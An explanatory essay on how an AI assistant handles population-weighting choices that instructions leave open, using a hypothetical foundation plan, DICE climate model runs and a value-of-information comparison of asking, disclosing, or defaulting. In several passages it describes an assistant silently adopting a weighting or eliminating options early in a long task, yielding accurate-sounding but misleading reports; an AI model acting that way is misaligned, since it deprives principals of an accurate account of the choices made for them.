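# Population-weighting choices in open-ended instructions: should an AI assistant ask, show alternatives, or choose a default?

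## Population choices that instructions leave open, and four ways to handle them

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live, and how well. Development plans and climate policies are such choices. Comparing their results requires a population weighting, which is a rule for how much the number of people who will exist should count alongside the quality of their lives. When instructions omit this rule, as they often do, an AI assistant making the comparison must either choose one, with or without saying so, or ask whoever gave the instructions.

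Suppose a foundation asks an assistant for a fifty-year development plan for a region, specifying only that the plan "does the most good". The foundation is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the assistant acts. The assistant arrives at two candidate plans. Plan A leads to 10 million people at wellbeing 80. Plan B, with more housing and more support for families, leads to 14 million people at wellbeing 65, including the same 10 million who would live under Plan A. Wellbeing here measures how well a whole life goes. A life below zero is not worth living, so everyone under either plan has a good life. Compared with Plan A, Plan B lowers the wellbeing of each of the 10 million by 15 points and adds 4 million people who would otherwise never exist.

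If both plans had the same number of people, the instruction would cause much less trouble, because the plan with the higher total wellbeing would also have the higher average. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, points out that someone can fully settle how to add up wellbeing in a fixed population without settling anything about populations of different sizes. Even if everyone at the foundation were a utilitarian, they could therefore disagree about A and B.

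### How the two plans rank

Write n for the number of people, w for their average wellbeing and c for a critical level.

| View | Value of a plan | Plan A | Plan B | Comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | n × w | 800 million | 910 million | B |
| Average | w | 80 | 65 | A |
| Person-affecting | summed wellbeing of those who exist under every option | 800 million | 650 million | A |
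| Critical-level, c = 10 | n × (w − c) | 700 million | 770 million | B |
| Critical-level, c = 40 | n × (w − c) | 400 million | 350 million | A |

On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of everyone's wellbeing. The 4 million extra people add 260 million points and the 10 million lose 150 million, so Plan B is better by 110 million. The best-known difficulty is that, for any large population with excellent lives, the view implies that some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. In the foundation's case, 801 million people at wellbeing 1 would be a better outcome than Plan A.

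The average view, which ranks outcomes by wellbeing per person, avoids this but has an arguably worse implication. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, named it the Sadistic Conclusion: it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are. Suppose a world contains one person with wellbeing of 100. Adding two people at +1 lowers the average to 34, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 49.5, so on the average view it is better to add the person whose life is not worth living.

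A second problem with averages, less famous but more practical, is that somebody has to decide whom to average over. Plan A wins by 80 to 65 only if the average covers just the region's inhabitants. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, proved that when there is a large enough background population unaffected by the choice, the average view ranks options as a critical-level view would, with the critical level at the background population's average. If the region is in a country with 100 million other people at wellbeing 20, the national average is 25.45 under Plan A and 25.53 under Plan B, so Plan B wins. An assistant that reports "average wellbeing" without saying whose leaves out a choice that determines which plan wins.

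On the critical-level view, an added life improves the outcome only if its wellbeing exceeds a set level, c. Plan B scores 910 − 14c and Plan A scores 800 − 10c (in millions), so Plan B ranks first when c is below 27.5 and Plan A ranks first when c is above it. A positive critical level blocks the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it, but brings back the Sadistic Conclusion. With c at 40, adding one person at wellbeing −5 ranks above adding ten people at 35, because the first counts as a loss of 45 points and the second as a loss of 50. Greaves describes the resulting dilemma, in which a low level permits vast populations with lives only just above it, while a high level makes it bad to create lives that are quite good.

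The same arithmetic makes the zero point of the wellbeing scale matter more than it might seem to. Suppose the assistant uses an index of living standards that runs from 0 to 100, and a life at 30 is only just worth living. After subtracting 30, Plan A has 10 million people at 50 and Plan B has 14 million at 35. The totals are 500 million and 490 million, so the total view now favours Plan A. Using the index without this adjustment introduces a critical level that nobody chose.

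Person-affecting views start from the idea that morality concerns what happens to people, and that creating new people is not in itself an improvement. The version in the table counts only people who exist whichever option the foundation chooses. All 10 million of the people who exist either way do better under Plan A, so Plan A ranks higher. Other versions count these people fully and everyone else for less.

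Neutrality about new people is hard to define. Greaves describes a puzzle from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose the region could gain 4 million people without making anyone else worse off, and they could live at wellbeing 5 or at wellbeing 65. If adding people leaves the world exactly as good as before, both enlarged regions are exactly as good as the original, and so as good as each other. But it is plainly better for the same 4 million people to live at 65 than at 5.

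Counting only the people who exist under every option avoids that problem, but it makes the ranking depend on which options are on the list. Suppose a variant, Plan B2, has the same 14 million people as Plan B, but with the original 10 million at 66 and the other 4 million at 10. If B and B2 are the only options, all 14 million count, and B wins by 910 million to 700 million. If Plan A is put back on the list, the 4 million stop counting because they don't exist under Plan A. B2 then beats B by 660 million to 650 million, although neither plan has changed.

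The example is also easy for person-affecting views because it stipulates that the same 10 million people live under both plans. Over fifty years, a real plan changes who meets whom and when they have children, and so who is born. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, observe that most of the people affected by climate policy will be born only if a particular policy goes ahead. The same would be true of much of the region's population in year fifty, so a rule that counts only people who exist under both plans would cover few people.

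### Why the assistant cannot look up the answer

An assistant can look up the boiling point of ethanol, but it can't settle the ranking of A and B that way, because reference works report a standing disagreement. Several proofs help explain why the disagreement persists. Arrhenius proved that any ranking of populations by welfare alone that satisfies three modest conditions implies at least one of three unwelcome conclusions: the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or the conclusion that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with higher average wellbeing. Later theorems reach similar results from weaker conditions. Greaves adds that the problem remains for people who reject the weighing of outcomes, because some versions of the theorems concern what one ought to choose rather than which outcome is better.

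Some people respond by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, which is the only move that gets around every known theorem at once. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers and economists agreed that a view can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. The statement is the closest thing the field has to a consensus document, but its signatories expressly declined to endorse the total view or any other. An assistant could therefore cite it in reply to anyone who thinks the Repugnant Conclusion rules out Plan B, but not as support for Plan B itself.

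The assistant could weight each view by how likely it is to be right. But Greaves and Ord found in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that, as the number of lives at stake grows, this procedure pushes towards whatever the total and critical-level views favour, even for someone who thinks those views improbable. In the foundation's case, if both populations were a thousand times larger, Plan B's lead under the total view would grow from 110 million points to 110 billion, while Plan A's lead under the average view would stay at 15. With large enough populations, Plan B would win the weighted comparison however small a probability the assistant gave the total view.

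The choice of view does not matter in every task. Researchers dispute how often the views rank real policies differently, as they do A and B. If all plausible weightings rank the same plan first, the assistant does not need to ask which one to use.

### Discounting

A fifty-year plan also raises the question of how much weight to give later effects. A discount rate is the percentage by which that weight falls each year. At 2 per cent, a benefit fifty years from now counts for 37 per cent of the same benefit today, and at 7 per cent it counts for about 3 per cent.

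The discount rate usually has two parts, which economists add together in the Ramsey rule: discount rate = δ + ηg. The first part, δ, is pure time preference, which gives later wellbeing less weight only because it is later. The second part, ηg, reflects the expectation that later people will be richer. It multiplies the growth rate of consumption, g, by η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If δ is zero, η is 1 and growth is 2 per cent, the discount rate is 2 per cent.

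Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, asked 29 philosophers the same questions that an earlier survey had asked 197 economists. An overall discount rate of 2 per cent was acceptable to 77 per cent of the economists and all but one of the philosophers. The median rate of pure time preference was 0.5 per cent among the economists and zero among the philosophers. The philosophers' figures rest on very few people, since only 15 of the 29 gave any numbers and some questions drew as few as 10 answers. Still, an assistant could reasonably rely on these results when choosing a discount rate, and it has nothing comparable for population weighting.

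The assistant could misapply the 2 per cent rate, though, because that rate is for consumption. The foundation's figures are in wellbeing, which already allows for the fact that money does less for the rich, so only δ should apply to them. Using the wrong rate could change which plan the total view favours. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 10 million people bear their loss of 150 million points at the start and the 260 million points for the extra people all arrive in year fifty. With δ at 0.5 per cent, the later gain counts for 203 million points, and the total view still favours Plan B. At 2 per cent, it counts for 97 million, and the total view favours Plan A. The switch comes at about 1.1 per cent.

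Discounting formulas also contain a population weighting. The standard formula multiplies each year's discount factor by the number of people alive and by their wellbeing, then adds up the years. Greaves explains in *Discounting for climate change* that economists normally use it with population fixed in advance, in which case it implies nothing about population ethics. Anyone who uses it to compare plans with different populations has adopted the total view. An assistant that copies the formula into a spreadsheet for such a comparison has also adopted that view, perhaps without considering the question.

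### Missing facts and open values

The foundation's request leaves out many different kinds of information. The assistant may be missing facts, such as the budget, the region's boundary, or whether the foundation's charter restricts it to helping people who already live there. The principal knows these facts or can look them up, so asking will produce largely accurate answers.

How much 4 million additional good lives should count against 15 points each for 10 million others is an open question of value, and the foundation's staff may never have considered it. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people cannot know in advance what they want in every possible situation, so they have to build specific preferences from more basic values as the need arises. If they are right, a question about population weighting prompts people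 to form a preference rather than report one they already had, and the wording of the question may help shape it.

The limited evidence on ordinary people's views fits this. Caviola and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, found that participants favoured populations with greater total wellbeing and those with greater average wellbeing, preferences that conflict for pairs like A and B. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the greater total. A programme officer who tentatively chooses the average might therefore answer differently a few days later without having learned any new fact.

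Missing facts and unsettled value choices can be mistaken for each other. If the foundation's board once adopted a policy of counting only current residents and their living standards, the population weighting is a missing fact, and the assistant should find the policy or ask for it. Conversely, the seemingly factual question "which region do you mean?" involves a value choice, because the boundary determines whose wellbeing goes into the average. The officer who wrote the request may be able to supply facts but have no authority to settle a value on the board's behalf.

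### Four ways to handle the choice

A silent default is a choice the assistant makes without telling the principal. The foundation receives a report recommending Plan B because it "generates 14 per cent more wellbeing". The figure is correct (910 is 13.75 per cent more than 800), but a reader could easily think that people in the region will be better off, when the 10 million will each be worse off. An assistant can also adopt a silent default without deciding to. Arrhenius and colleagues repeat Broome's observation that policymakers almost universally ignore the effects of policy on population size, possibly because they feel that extra people make the world neither better nor worse. An assistant with the same habit would recommend Plan A because it left the 4 million out of its calculation, and leaving them out is one of the rival answers, though it may not feel like one.

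With a stated assumption, the assistant still makes the choice but discloses it so that the principal can correct it. Beside the recommendation in its report, the assistant might write, "This ranking adds up everyone's wellbeing, including that of 4 million people who would exist only under Plan B. If you care about wellbeing per person, Plan A comes first." The second sentence matters most because it shows how a different choice would change the ranking. An appendix note that "utilities were aggregated additively" would disclose the same assumption to an economist, but a foundation officer would learn almost nothing from it and would not know there was anything to correct.

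Side-by-side results are computed under several weightings and shown together, much as in the table above. The assistant does not have to pick a winner, and the foundation can see that its choice depends on how it regards the extra people. But the assistant still chooses which weightings to show. Plan A ranks first in three rows of the table and Plan B in two, which could look like a majority, yet replacing the critical level of 40 with one of 20 would reverse the count. The foundation also still has to decide, and it has to read five rankings instead of the one it expected.

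The assistant can ask the principal a clarifying question, before or during the work, to settle what the instructions left open. It might write: "Some plans would lead to a larger population with somewhat lower living standards. Should I count it as a benefit in itself that more people get to live good lives, or look only at how well people live?" The principal can read this in a minute but may need a board meeting to answer it, and the work may have to wait. The question also offers only two answers, while the literature has at least four. Asking about a missing fact causes few of these problems, which is one reason to sort the gaps in an instruction before deciding how to handle them.

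The four can combine. An assistant could ask, carry on under a stated assumption while it waits, and add side-by-side results for the finalists.

### Early choices in long tasks

If the foundation had supplied Plans A and B and asked only for a comparison, a silent default would do limited harm, because a careful reader could see the populations and wellbeing levels and redo the calculation. A silent default could do more harm in a long-horizon task, where an agent carries out many dependent steps with little supervision, because the earlier steps produce the plans being compared.

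Suppose the assistant first chooses income per person as its indicator of success, because the data are good. It uses this to screen two hundred possible projects, and the housing and family-support schemes score badly because they increase population faster than income. It combines the remaining projects into twenty draft plans, keeps the five with the highest income per person, and spends most of its effort refining those. All five lead to a population of about 10 million, and none resembles Plan B.

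The usual remedies work poorly at this point. If the assistant ranked the five finalists under every view in the table, the rankings would be almost identical, because plans with equal populations rank the same by total, by average and by any critical level. The foundation would read that the recommendation is robust to the choice of population weighting. Even if the assistant also disclosed that it had ranked the finalists by income per person, the foundation would have no way of knowing that a plan for 14 million people had been eliminated in the first hour.

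Corrections also take more work as the project goes on. On the first day, the foundation can change the weighting with one sentence. Once the assistant has built the budgets, land-use maps and schedule around 10 million people, the same change would mean redoing most of the work, and a foundation with a deadline may decide to keep a weighting it would otherwise change. The assistant therefore has to disclose the weighting when it picks the indicator, but at that stage choosing income per person looks like a decision about data.

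## Climate model runs: when the weighting changes the recommendation

Plans A and B are invented, with figures that make the views conflict. Climate policy is a better test of how often the views disagree, because economists have run the same model under a total and an average objective and compared the results.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, asked whether society should promote total wellbeing, average wellbeing or something else, and warned that the answer "will make a great difference to the conclusions we reach". Arrhenius and colleagues also quote Broome, who worries that a small chance of catastrophe may account for much of the expected harm from climate change, that the loss of population may account for much of what is bad about a catastrophe, and that nobody knows what value to put on that loss. If Broome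 is right, an assistant planning a region's next fifty years would need an answer in population ethics before it could recommend much.

### How DICE scores a policy

Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, examined the question with DICE, the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model built by the economist William Nordhaus. DICE treats the world as one region and covers 300 years. In each period, labour, capital and technology produce output, and output causes emissions. A carbon price reduces emissions but costs money. The remaining emissions warm the planet, and warming destroys a share of later output that rises with the square of the temperature increase. Consumption is the output left after mitigation costs, climate damage and savings. A formula converts the average person's consumption into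 wellbeing, and each extra dollar adds less as people get richer.

The user supplies the population path, and nothing in the model changes it. The optimisation then finds the carbon prices that give the highest score over the whole period.

The population weighting is part of that score. L is the number of people in year t, u is the average person's wellbeing in that year, and δ is the rate of pure time preference, as in the Ramsey rule.

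Total objective: add up L × u ÷ (1 + δ)^t over all years.

Average objective: add up u ÷ (1 + δ)^t over all years.

The two objectives differ only in the factor L, but L has a large effect on how much the future counts. Suppose population grows by 1 per cent a year and δ is 1.5 per cent. Relative to average wellbeing today, average wellbeing in year 100 has a weight of (1.01 ÷ 1.015)^100, or about 0.61, under the total objective and (1 ÷ 1.015)^100, or about 0.23, under the average objective. Under the total objective, population growth offsets most of the discounting, leaving an effective rate of roughly 0.5 per cent a year. Since people pay for climate policy mostly now and benefit from it mostly later, the weight on year 100 largely determines how much it is worth paying.

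### What happened to the carbon price

Scovronick and colleagues ran DICE with the United Nations' low, medium and high population projections, each of which assumes half a child more per woman than the one below it. They kept Nordhaus's value for δ, 1.5 per cent. Their main measure was the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In the model, this equals the best carbon price.

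Under the total objective, the social cost of carbon in 2025 was 85 per cent higher on the high population path than on the low path. By 2050 the gap was 120 per cent. Under the average objective, the 2025 gap was only 5 per cent.

A larger population affects the carbon price because more people produce more emissions and because warming harms more people. To separate these effects, the team used one population path in the economy and a different one in the score. For the first few decades, the carbon price followed the path used in the score, and the emissions effect became the larger one only late in the century. The average objective leaves the number of people harmed out of the score, so its carbon price barely responds to population at first and catches up later.

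The team also ran a version of the model with separate regions. Under the total objective, the 2025 carbon price was $30.37 a tonne on the medium path and $23.53 on the low one. Lowering population growth only in sub-Saharan Africa cut the medium-path price by 10.9 per cent, more than lowering it in any other single region.

The gap between the high and low population paths is equivalent to about 1.4 percentage points of population growth a year until 2200. Under the total objective, switching between them changes the best policy about as much as moving δ between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent, which covers the values common in climate economics. Economists had argued over that range for years, while every leading cost-benefit climate model used the total objective and hardly anyone tested an alternative. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2019) likewise argues that the debate about discounting is too narrow,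 and that population ethics matters as much. An assistant that downloaded a standard model and varied only the discount rate would leave the total view untested.

The team compared the effect of changing the discount rate with the effect of switching between two population forecasts under the total view. Lutz, in *How population growth relates to climate change*, a commentary published with the paper, describes the comparison differently, saying that the choice between the total and average views matters as much as the choice of discount rate. On the medium path, switching views has a smaller effect than switching forecasts. Dropping L from the score is like adding the population growth rate to δ, and medium-path growth is only about 0.75 per cent a year up to 2050 and slower after that.

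### The average in the average objective

Total and average wellbeing rank options identically when every option has the same population, and in DICE the carbon price never changes population. It is therefore puzzling that the two objectives gave different prices.

The average objective in these runs averages wellbeing within each period and then adds those averages, so a period with many people counts no more than one with few. Suppose a policy lowers the wellbeing of 10 million people by 3 points each and later raises the wellbeing of 20 million people by 2 points each. Ignoring discounting, total wellbeing rises by 10 million points, and the average across all 30 million people rises by a third of a point. But the sum of the two generations' averages falls by 1 point (−3 + 2), so the policy is a mistake by that measure.

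Scovronick and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity in their appendix. One alternative, dynamic average utilitarianism, divides the discounted total by the discounted number of people. With population fixed, that divisor is the same for every policy, so this version of the average view recommends the same carbon price as the total view.

The gap between 85 and 5 per cent is therefore weaker evidence for the IPCC's worry than it first appears. It shows that the carbon price depends heavily on whether the score weights each period by its population. Somebody who cares about wellbeing per person, averaged over everyone who will live, can accept the carbon price from the total objective. An assistant that offered a principal "the average view" on a carbon tax would have to say which average it meant, because the choice can change the recommended price.

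Critical levels make no difference to the carbon price either, again because population is fixed.

### Whether a smaller population is better

The views conflict more sharply when the options differ in population. Scovronick and colleagues scored the three population paths, each with its own best climate policy. The table gives each score as a percentage of the medium path's.

| Objective | High path | Medium path | Low path |
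| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 99.5 | 100 | 100.6 |
| Total, critical level $3,775.50 a year | 192.3 | 100 | 40.4 |
| Total, critical level $730.50 a year | 144.0 | 100 | 71.1 |

The average objective slightly favours a smaller population, while the total objective strongly favours a larger one. The strength of the total objective's preference depends on the critical level, the income at which adding a life counts as neither an improvement nor a loss. DICE's standard formula puts this level at $3,775.50 a year, a figure that Nordhaus's equations imply without any explicit ethical argument. Lowering it to $730.50 roughly halves the low-population path's percentage loss. The ranking is less sensitive to the critical level, and the high and low paths tie only when it reaches $43,915, about the United Kingdom's income per person at the time.

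Many climate researchers had recommended slower population growth as a way to limit warming. In DICE, that recommendation follows only from something like the average objective, but all the models in use had the total objective.

The cost figures could easily mislead an assistant. Under the total objective with a 2°C limit on warming, moving from the medium to the low path saved $30 billion a year in mitigation costs in 2020 and $157 billion in 2050. Estimated funding gaps in poorer countries were about $5 billion a year for family planning and $40 billion for education, so an assistant could truthfully report that these programmes might pay for themselves through cheaper climate policy. But much of the near-term saving arises because, with fewer people to protect, the total objective puts less weight on future climate damage. The low path also scores far below the medium one under the same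 objective. Neither figure includes the programmes' other benefits, such as better health for mothers and children, which may be the best reasons for funding them.

### The reply that the views agree

Arrhenius and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the DICE runs, think the IPCC's worry may be overstated. They offer two replies.

All plausible views might recommend the same policy. In one imagined choice of how far to decarbonise, from 0 to 100 per cent, 100 per cent is best on both the total and average views. Stopping at 90 per cent would be slightly worse on the average view and much worse on the total view, but people could choose the best option without settling that difference.

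For broad questions about the direction of climate policy, the DICE runs fit this reply. Under both objectives, the best policy includes a carbon price, and a larger population raises that price and lowers the best peak temperature. Even there the agreement is limited, because on an "ultralow" population path, with fertility settling at 1.5 children per woman, full decarbonisation was never optimal under the total objective.

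The choice of weighting matters more for the size of a carbon tax. In the decarbonisation example, both views favour the same option because it is at the end of the range. The best near-term carbon price in DICE is somewhere in the middle, where the cost of a little more mitigation equals its benefit, so any change in the weight on later years changes the price. Arrhenius and colleagues concede that a politician who has to trade climate policy against health care needs to know how much worse 95 per cent decarbonisation is than 100 per cent, and can't learn this from agreement about the best option.

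Their more realistic example is a programme of education and support for young women in poorer countries. They suppose that it improves participants' lives, raises average wellbeing later on, and leads some women to choose to have fewer children. They also suppose that, by reducing the threat from climate change, it adds more good lives in later centuries than it prevents in this one. On those assumptions, total and average wellbeing both rise, and every plausible view supports the programme.

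The last assumption matters most, because without it the total view has to count the missing lives as a loss. DICE can't test it, because climate damage in the model never changes how many people are born. *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same economists, makes it look doubtful. It compared a shrinking world population with one that stabilises at about 13.5 billion. By 2200 the stabilised world had over 6 billion more people but was only 0.08°C warmer, at 4.25°C instead of 4.17°C.

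This is because birth rates take generations to change the size of a population, and by then each person's emissions should be much lower. In a simplified version of the calculation, the team assumed that emissions per person fall by 1.8 per cent a year. Holding the population steady, instead of letting it shrink by 0.2 per cent a year, then adds only about 5 per cent to the long-run stock of greenhouse gases. Even in a pessimistic scenario with about 6°C of warming, the larger population added less than half a degree. Kuruc (2026), a member of the team, has since restated the conclusion that the direct environmental benefits of a smaller population would be negligible. If so, fewer births now would do little to protect later lives from climate change, and on the total view the case for the programme would have to rest on its other benefits.

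### When new facts move the views

The 2025 model also casts doubt on the average objective's slight preference for fewer people. Standard DICE assumes that technology improves at the same pace regardless of population size. Budolfson and colleagues changed this so that a larger workforce produces more innovation, and they counted children and retired people separately from workers. In all 192 variants they tried, the larger population eventually had higher income per person, even after climate damage.

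For the first few decades, however, the larger population had lower income per person, because the extra children consume before they work. The authors do not say which path is better, and they did not add up the gains and losses over time. An average objective with heavy discounting might still favour the smaller population. One with little discounting would probably favour the larger, as the total view does, and the principal would then no longer need to choose between the two views. A view that counts only people already alive would still give most weight to the early loss of income.

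Lutz argues that the total and average views agree in the opposite direction. He compares a future of rapid education, in which world population peaks at about 8.5 billion around mid-century, with one of stalled education and almost 13 billion people by 2100. He thinks the first is better up to 2100 on both views, because the difference in average wellbeing outweighs the difference in numbers. The larger population is about 50 per cent bigger, so average wellbeing in the smaller one would have to be about 50 per cent higher for the total view to favour it. That may well be true, but Lutz gives no calculation, and the percentage depends on where the wellbeing scale has its zero. Because schooling and population change together, the comparison supports expanding education but is much weaker evidence on whether fewer births would be good if schooling stayed the same.

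An assistant also can't safely guess the result from the name of the view. Lawson and Spears, in *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints*, studied populations that depend on a resource that runs out. They found that if the discount rate is low enough, a planner closer to the total view may prefer a smaller population today than a planner closer to the average view would, even though the total view gives more weight to the number of people.

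### Extinction risk

Broome worried mainly about catastrophe, which standard DICE runs leave out. If warming could end humanity, climate policy would affect how many people ever live, and population weighting would matter even for a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people may still emit.

In the 2019 conference paper *When opposites attract*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues compared 250 carbon budgets, from 400 to 5,800 billion tonnes. They could adjust their formula gradually from the average view, here a true average over everyone who ever lives, to the total view. They assumed that humanity faces a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, plus a further risk for each degree of warming above 1°C.

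When the further risk was one in ten million a year for each degree of warming, the weighting could change the best budget a great deal. At one fairly high setting for aversion to inequality between generations, the best budget was 5,000 billion tonnes on the average view, which would allow more than 3°C of warming, and less than 1,600 billion on the total view, which would keep warming close to 2°C. When the further risk was between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, the tightest budget, 400 billion tonnes, was best under every weighting. At one in ten, the best budget became looser again, because future people were so unlikely to exist that saving for them made little sense.

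Whether the views agree therefore depends on a probability nobody can measure. If that probability is one in ten million, a century at 10°C of warming would lower humanity's chance of survival from 0.90479 to 0.90471. Méjean and colleagues call their settings illustrative, since there is no record of past extinctions to fit them to.

Two later papers by the same team support the general pattern. *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (2020) reports that a preference for large populations and a low aversion to inequality each favour the most ambitious policy. *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023) considers a sharp fall in population and consumption, and again finds that the best carbon budget shrinks as the preference for large populations grows, although that preference makes almost no difference when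 aversion to inequality is extreme.

### Whether realistic limits remove the problem

The other reply from Arrhenius and colleagues concerns the impossibility proofs, which assume that populations can be any size, whereas any real policy involves a limited number of people. The limit can be generous, such as 10^80, an estimate of the number of atoms in the universe. They restrict most of the principles in Arrhenius's original proof to populations within the limit, and prove that a view can then satisfy all the principles and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. One such view ranks populations by total wellbeing up to the limit, and beyond it the value of additional people levels off.

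This helps somebody who likes the total view but finds the Repugnant Conclusion intolerable, since they can use the total view for policy and postpone the question of how to rank enormous populations. The authors doubt that it removes the discomfort. If an excellent life is worth 100 barely good ones and the limit is 10^58 lives, then on the total view some vast population of barely good lives is still better than a population of up to 10^56 excellent ones. They also suspect that there may be new impossibility proofs that apply to populations within the limit.

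For an assistant, the more serious shortcoming is that the reply does not reconcile the views. They still rank Plans A and B differently, even though both plans are well inside any sensible limit. Arrhenius and colleagues accept that someone who leans towards the average view could not use this argument. Within the limit, their restricted principles also rule out a positive critical level, which is one of the positions in dispute.

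### Computing before asking

The first reply suggests a practical test. The assistant computes the result under several population weightings and raises the choice with the principal only if the recommendation changes. In DICE, this test means deleting one factor from the score. Scovronick and colleagues published their spreadsheets so that others could rerun them.

Suppose the foundation's assistant finds a Plan C, under which 14 million people live at wellbeing 82, including the 10 million who would live under Plan A. Plan C beats Plan A on total wellbeing, on average wellbeing, for the people who exist either way, and at any critical level below 87. If the foundation is choosing only between A and C, the assistant would waste the foundation's time by asking about population ethics. Between A and B, the recommendation depends on the weighting, so the question is worth asking.

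The assistant has to compare the decisions that each weighting recommends, because the scores will nearly always differ. A principal deciding whether to support any carbon tax may get the same answer under every weighting, while one setting the rate may not. The weightings disagree more about whether to fund family planning mainly for its effect on population, and critical levels matter for that decision although they didn't for the tax. The assistant should also vary uncertain facts alongside the weightings, because the choice of weighting could matter at Méjean and colleagues' lowest extinction risk but not at a higher one.

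As with side-by-side results, the assistant picks the weightings, so the test can miss one that would change the recommendation. If it compared Plans A and B using the total view and a critical level of 10, Plan B would come out ahead both times and the question would seem settled. The instruction "try the average view" is also incomplete, because Tarsney and Thomas cite a classification with at least twelve versions of that view. They add that philosophers often discuss the view but rarely endorse it, which an assistant might take as a reason to skip it.

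Other weights in a model can change the effect of the population weighting. Some regional climate models use Negishi weights, which give more weight to wellbeing in rich regions so that the best policy does not involve large transfers to poor ones. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) compares the resulting carbon price with the price when everyone's wellbeing counts equally. Faster population growth in poorer countries widens the gap between the two prices. An assistant that varied only the population weighting in a model with Negishi weights could underestimate how much the additional people in those countries matter.

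The assistant can report the critical level at which the recommendation changes, which is more informative than the results at two or three levels it happened to choose. That level is 27.5 for Plans A and B, and an income of $43,915 a year for the high and low population paths in DICE. Somebody still has to judge whether such a level is plausible. Scovronick and colleagues consider even $10,000 too high, because it would mean that adding people with the income of an average citizen of Morocco or Ukraine makes the world worse. Most people would probably agree, but an assistant that therefore dropped every level above $10,000 would report that the total view always prefers the larger population, without telling its principal that this result depends on the cutoff.

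## Theory: when a question is worth its cost

Rerunning an analysis under several weightings shows whether the choice between them matters. Where it does, as with Plans A and B, the assistant still has to decide whether to ask, because a question takes the principal's time and the answer may be unreliable. Decision theorists weigh such drawbacks against the benefits using the value of information, an idea from the 1960s that measures how much better a decision is likely to turn out if somebody learns a fact or preference first. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents. The paper's agent estimates how good its best action would be now and after each possible answer, and asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

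### Four strategies compared

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the foundation holds the total view and a 30 per cent chance that it holds the average view. If the assistant has to guess, it will recommend Plan B. The comparison needs six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | chance that the principal holds the less likely view | 0.3 |
| L | loss from following the wrong view | 100 |
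| k | cost of a question | 5 |
| e | chance that the answer misreports the principal's view | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| r | chance that the principal notices and corrects a stated assumption | 0.5 |
| m | cost of a late correction | 40 |

The values are illustrative. Costs are in thousands of dollars, and L is what the foundation would pay to avoid getting a plan that is wrong by its own standards.

A silent default is wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is pL, or 30. No question can be worth more than that, since even a perfectly reliable answer can only eliminate this loss.

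If the assistant asks and acts on the answer, it goes wrong only when the answer is wrong. The expected loss is eL + k, which is 15 if one answer in ten is wrong and 25 if one in five is.

With a stated assumption, the assistant goes ahead with Plan B and discloses the weighting. If the foundation holds the average view, it notices with probability r and has the work redone, at a loss of m. If it doesn't notice, it loses L. The expected loss is p[(1 − r)L + rm], or 0.3 × (50 + 20) = 21.

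For side-by-side results, let t be the effort of preparing and reading the extra rankings, and f the chance that the principal picks the plan that goes against their own view. The expected loss is fL + t. Suppose t is 12, more than the effort of a short question, and seeing the actual plans halves the error rate, so f = e/2.

| Strategy | Expected loss | If e = 0.1 | If e = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
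| Silent default | pL | 30 | 30 |
| Stated assumption | p[(1 − r)L + rm] | 21 | 21 |
| Clarifying question | eL + k | 15 | 25 |
| Side-by-side results | fL + t | 17 | 22 |

Asking is best when fewer than 14 per cent of answers are wrong, showing results side by side is best between 14 and 18 per cent, and stating an assumption is best above that. Showing results side by side is a close second in both columns, but it depends on the principal reading them. If one principal in five simply takes the top row, and that row is Plan B, the loss in the first column rises from 17 to 22.

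Three of these quantities have to be estimated by experiment. The chance of a correction, r, depends on how strongly people stick with a preset option, and the error rate, e, depends partly on how the assistant words the question. The cost of correction, m, grows as the work proceeds. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by capping the value of clarification at its initial value times the share of work that doesn't yet depend on the missing information. When m reaches 100, correcting the plan costs as much as leaving it uncorrected, so stating the assumption is no better than leaving it unstated.

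The formula for a stated assumption also understates the expected loss, because it treats every correction as accurate. Suppose that people who notice the assumption make mistakes as often as people who answer a question, so that some foundations with the total view wrongly ask for Plan A and also need rework. The expected loss becomes 26.8 when e is 0.1 and 32.6 when e is 0.2, and asking is better in both cases. But mistaken corrections should be rarer than mistaken answers, because people who see their own view written down have little reason to object to it. The true loss is therefore probably between the estimates from the two versions.

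### What makes a question worthless

Compared with a silent default, asking saves (p − e)L before subtracting the cost of asking. If e is as large as p, asking saves nothing, because the assistant should ignore the answer and keep its default. For example, an assistant that is already 90 per cent sure of the principal's view gains nothing from an answer that is wrong one time in ten. Asking about population weighting may therefore save little, since the assistant may know little about the principal's view and the principal may not know much more.

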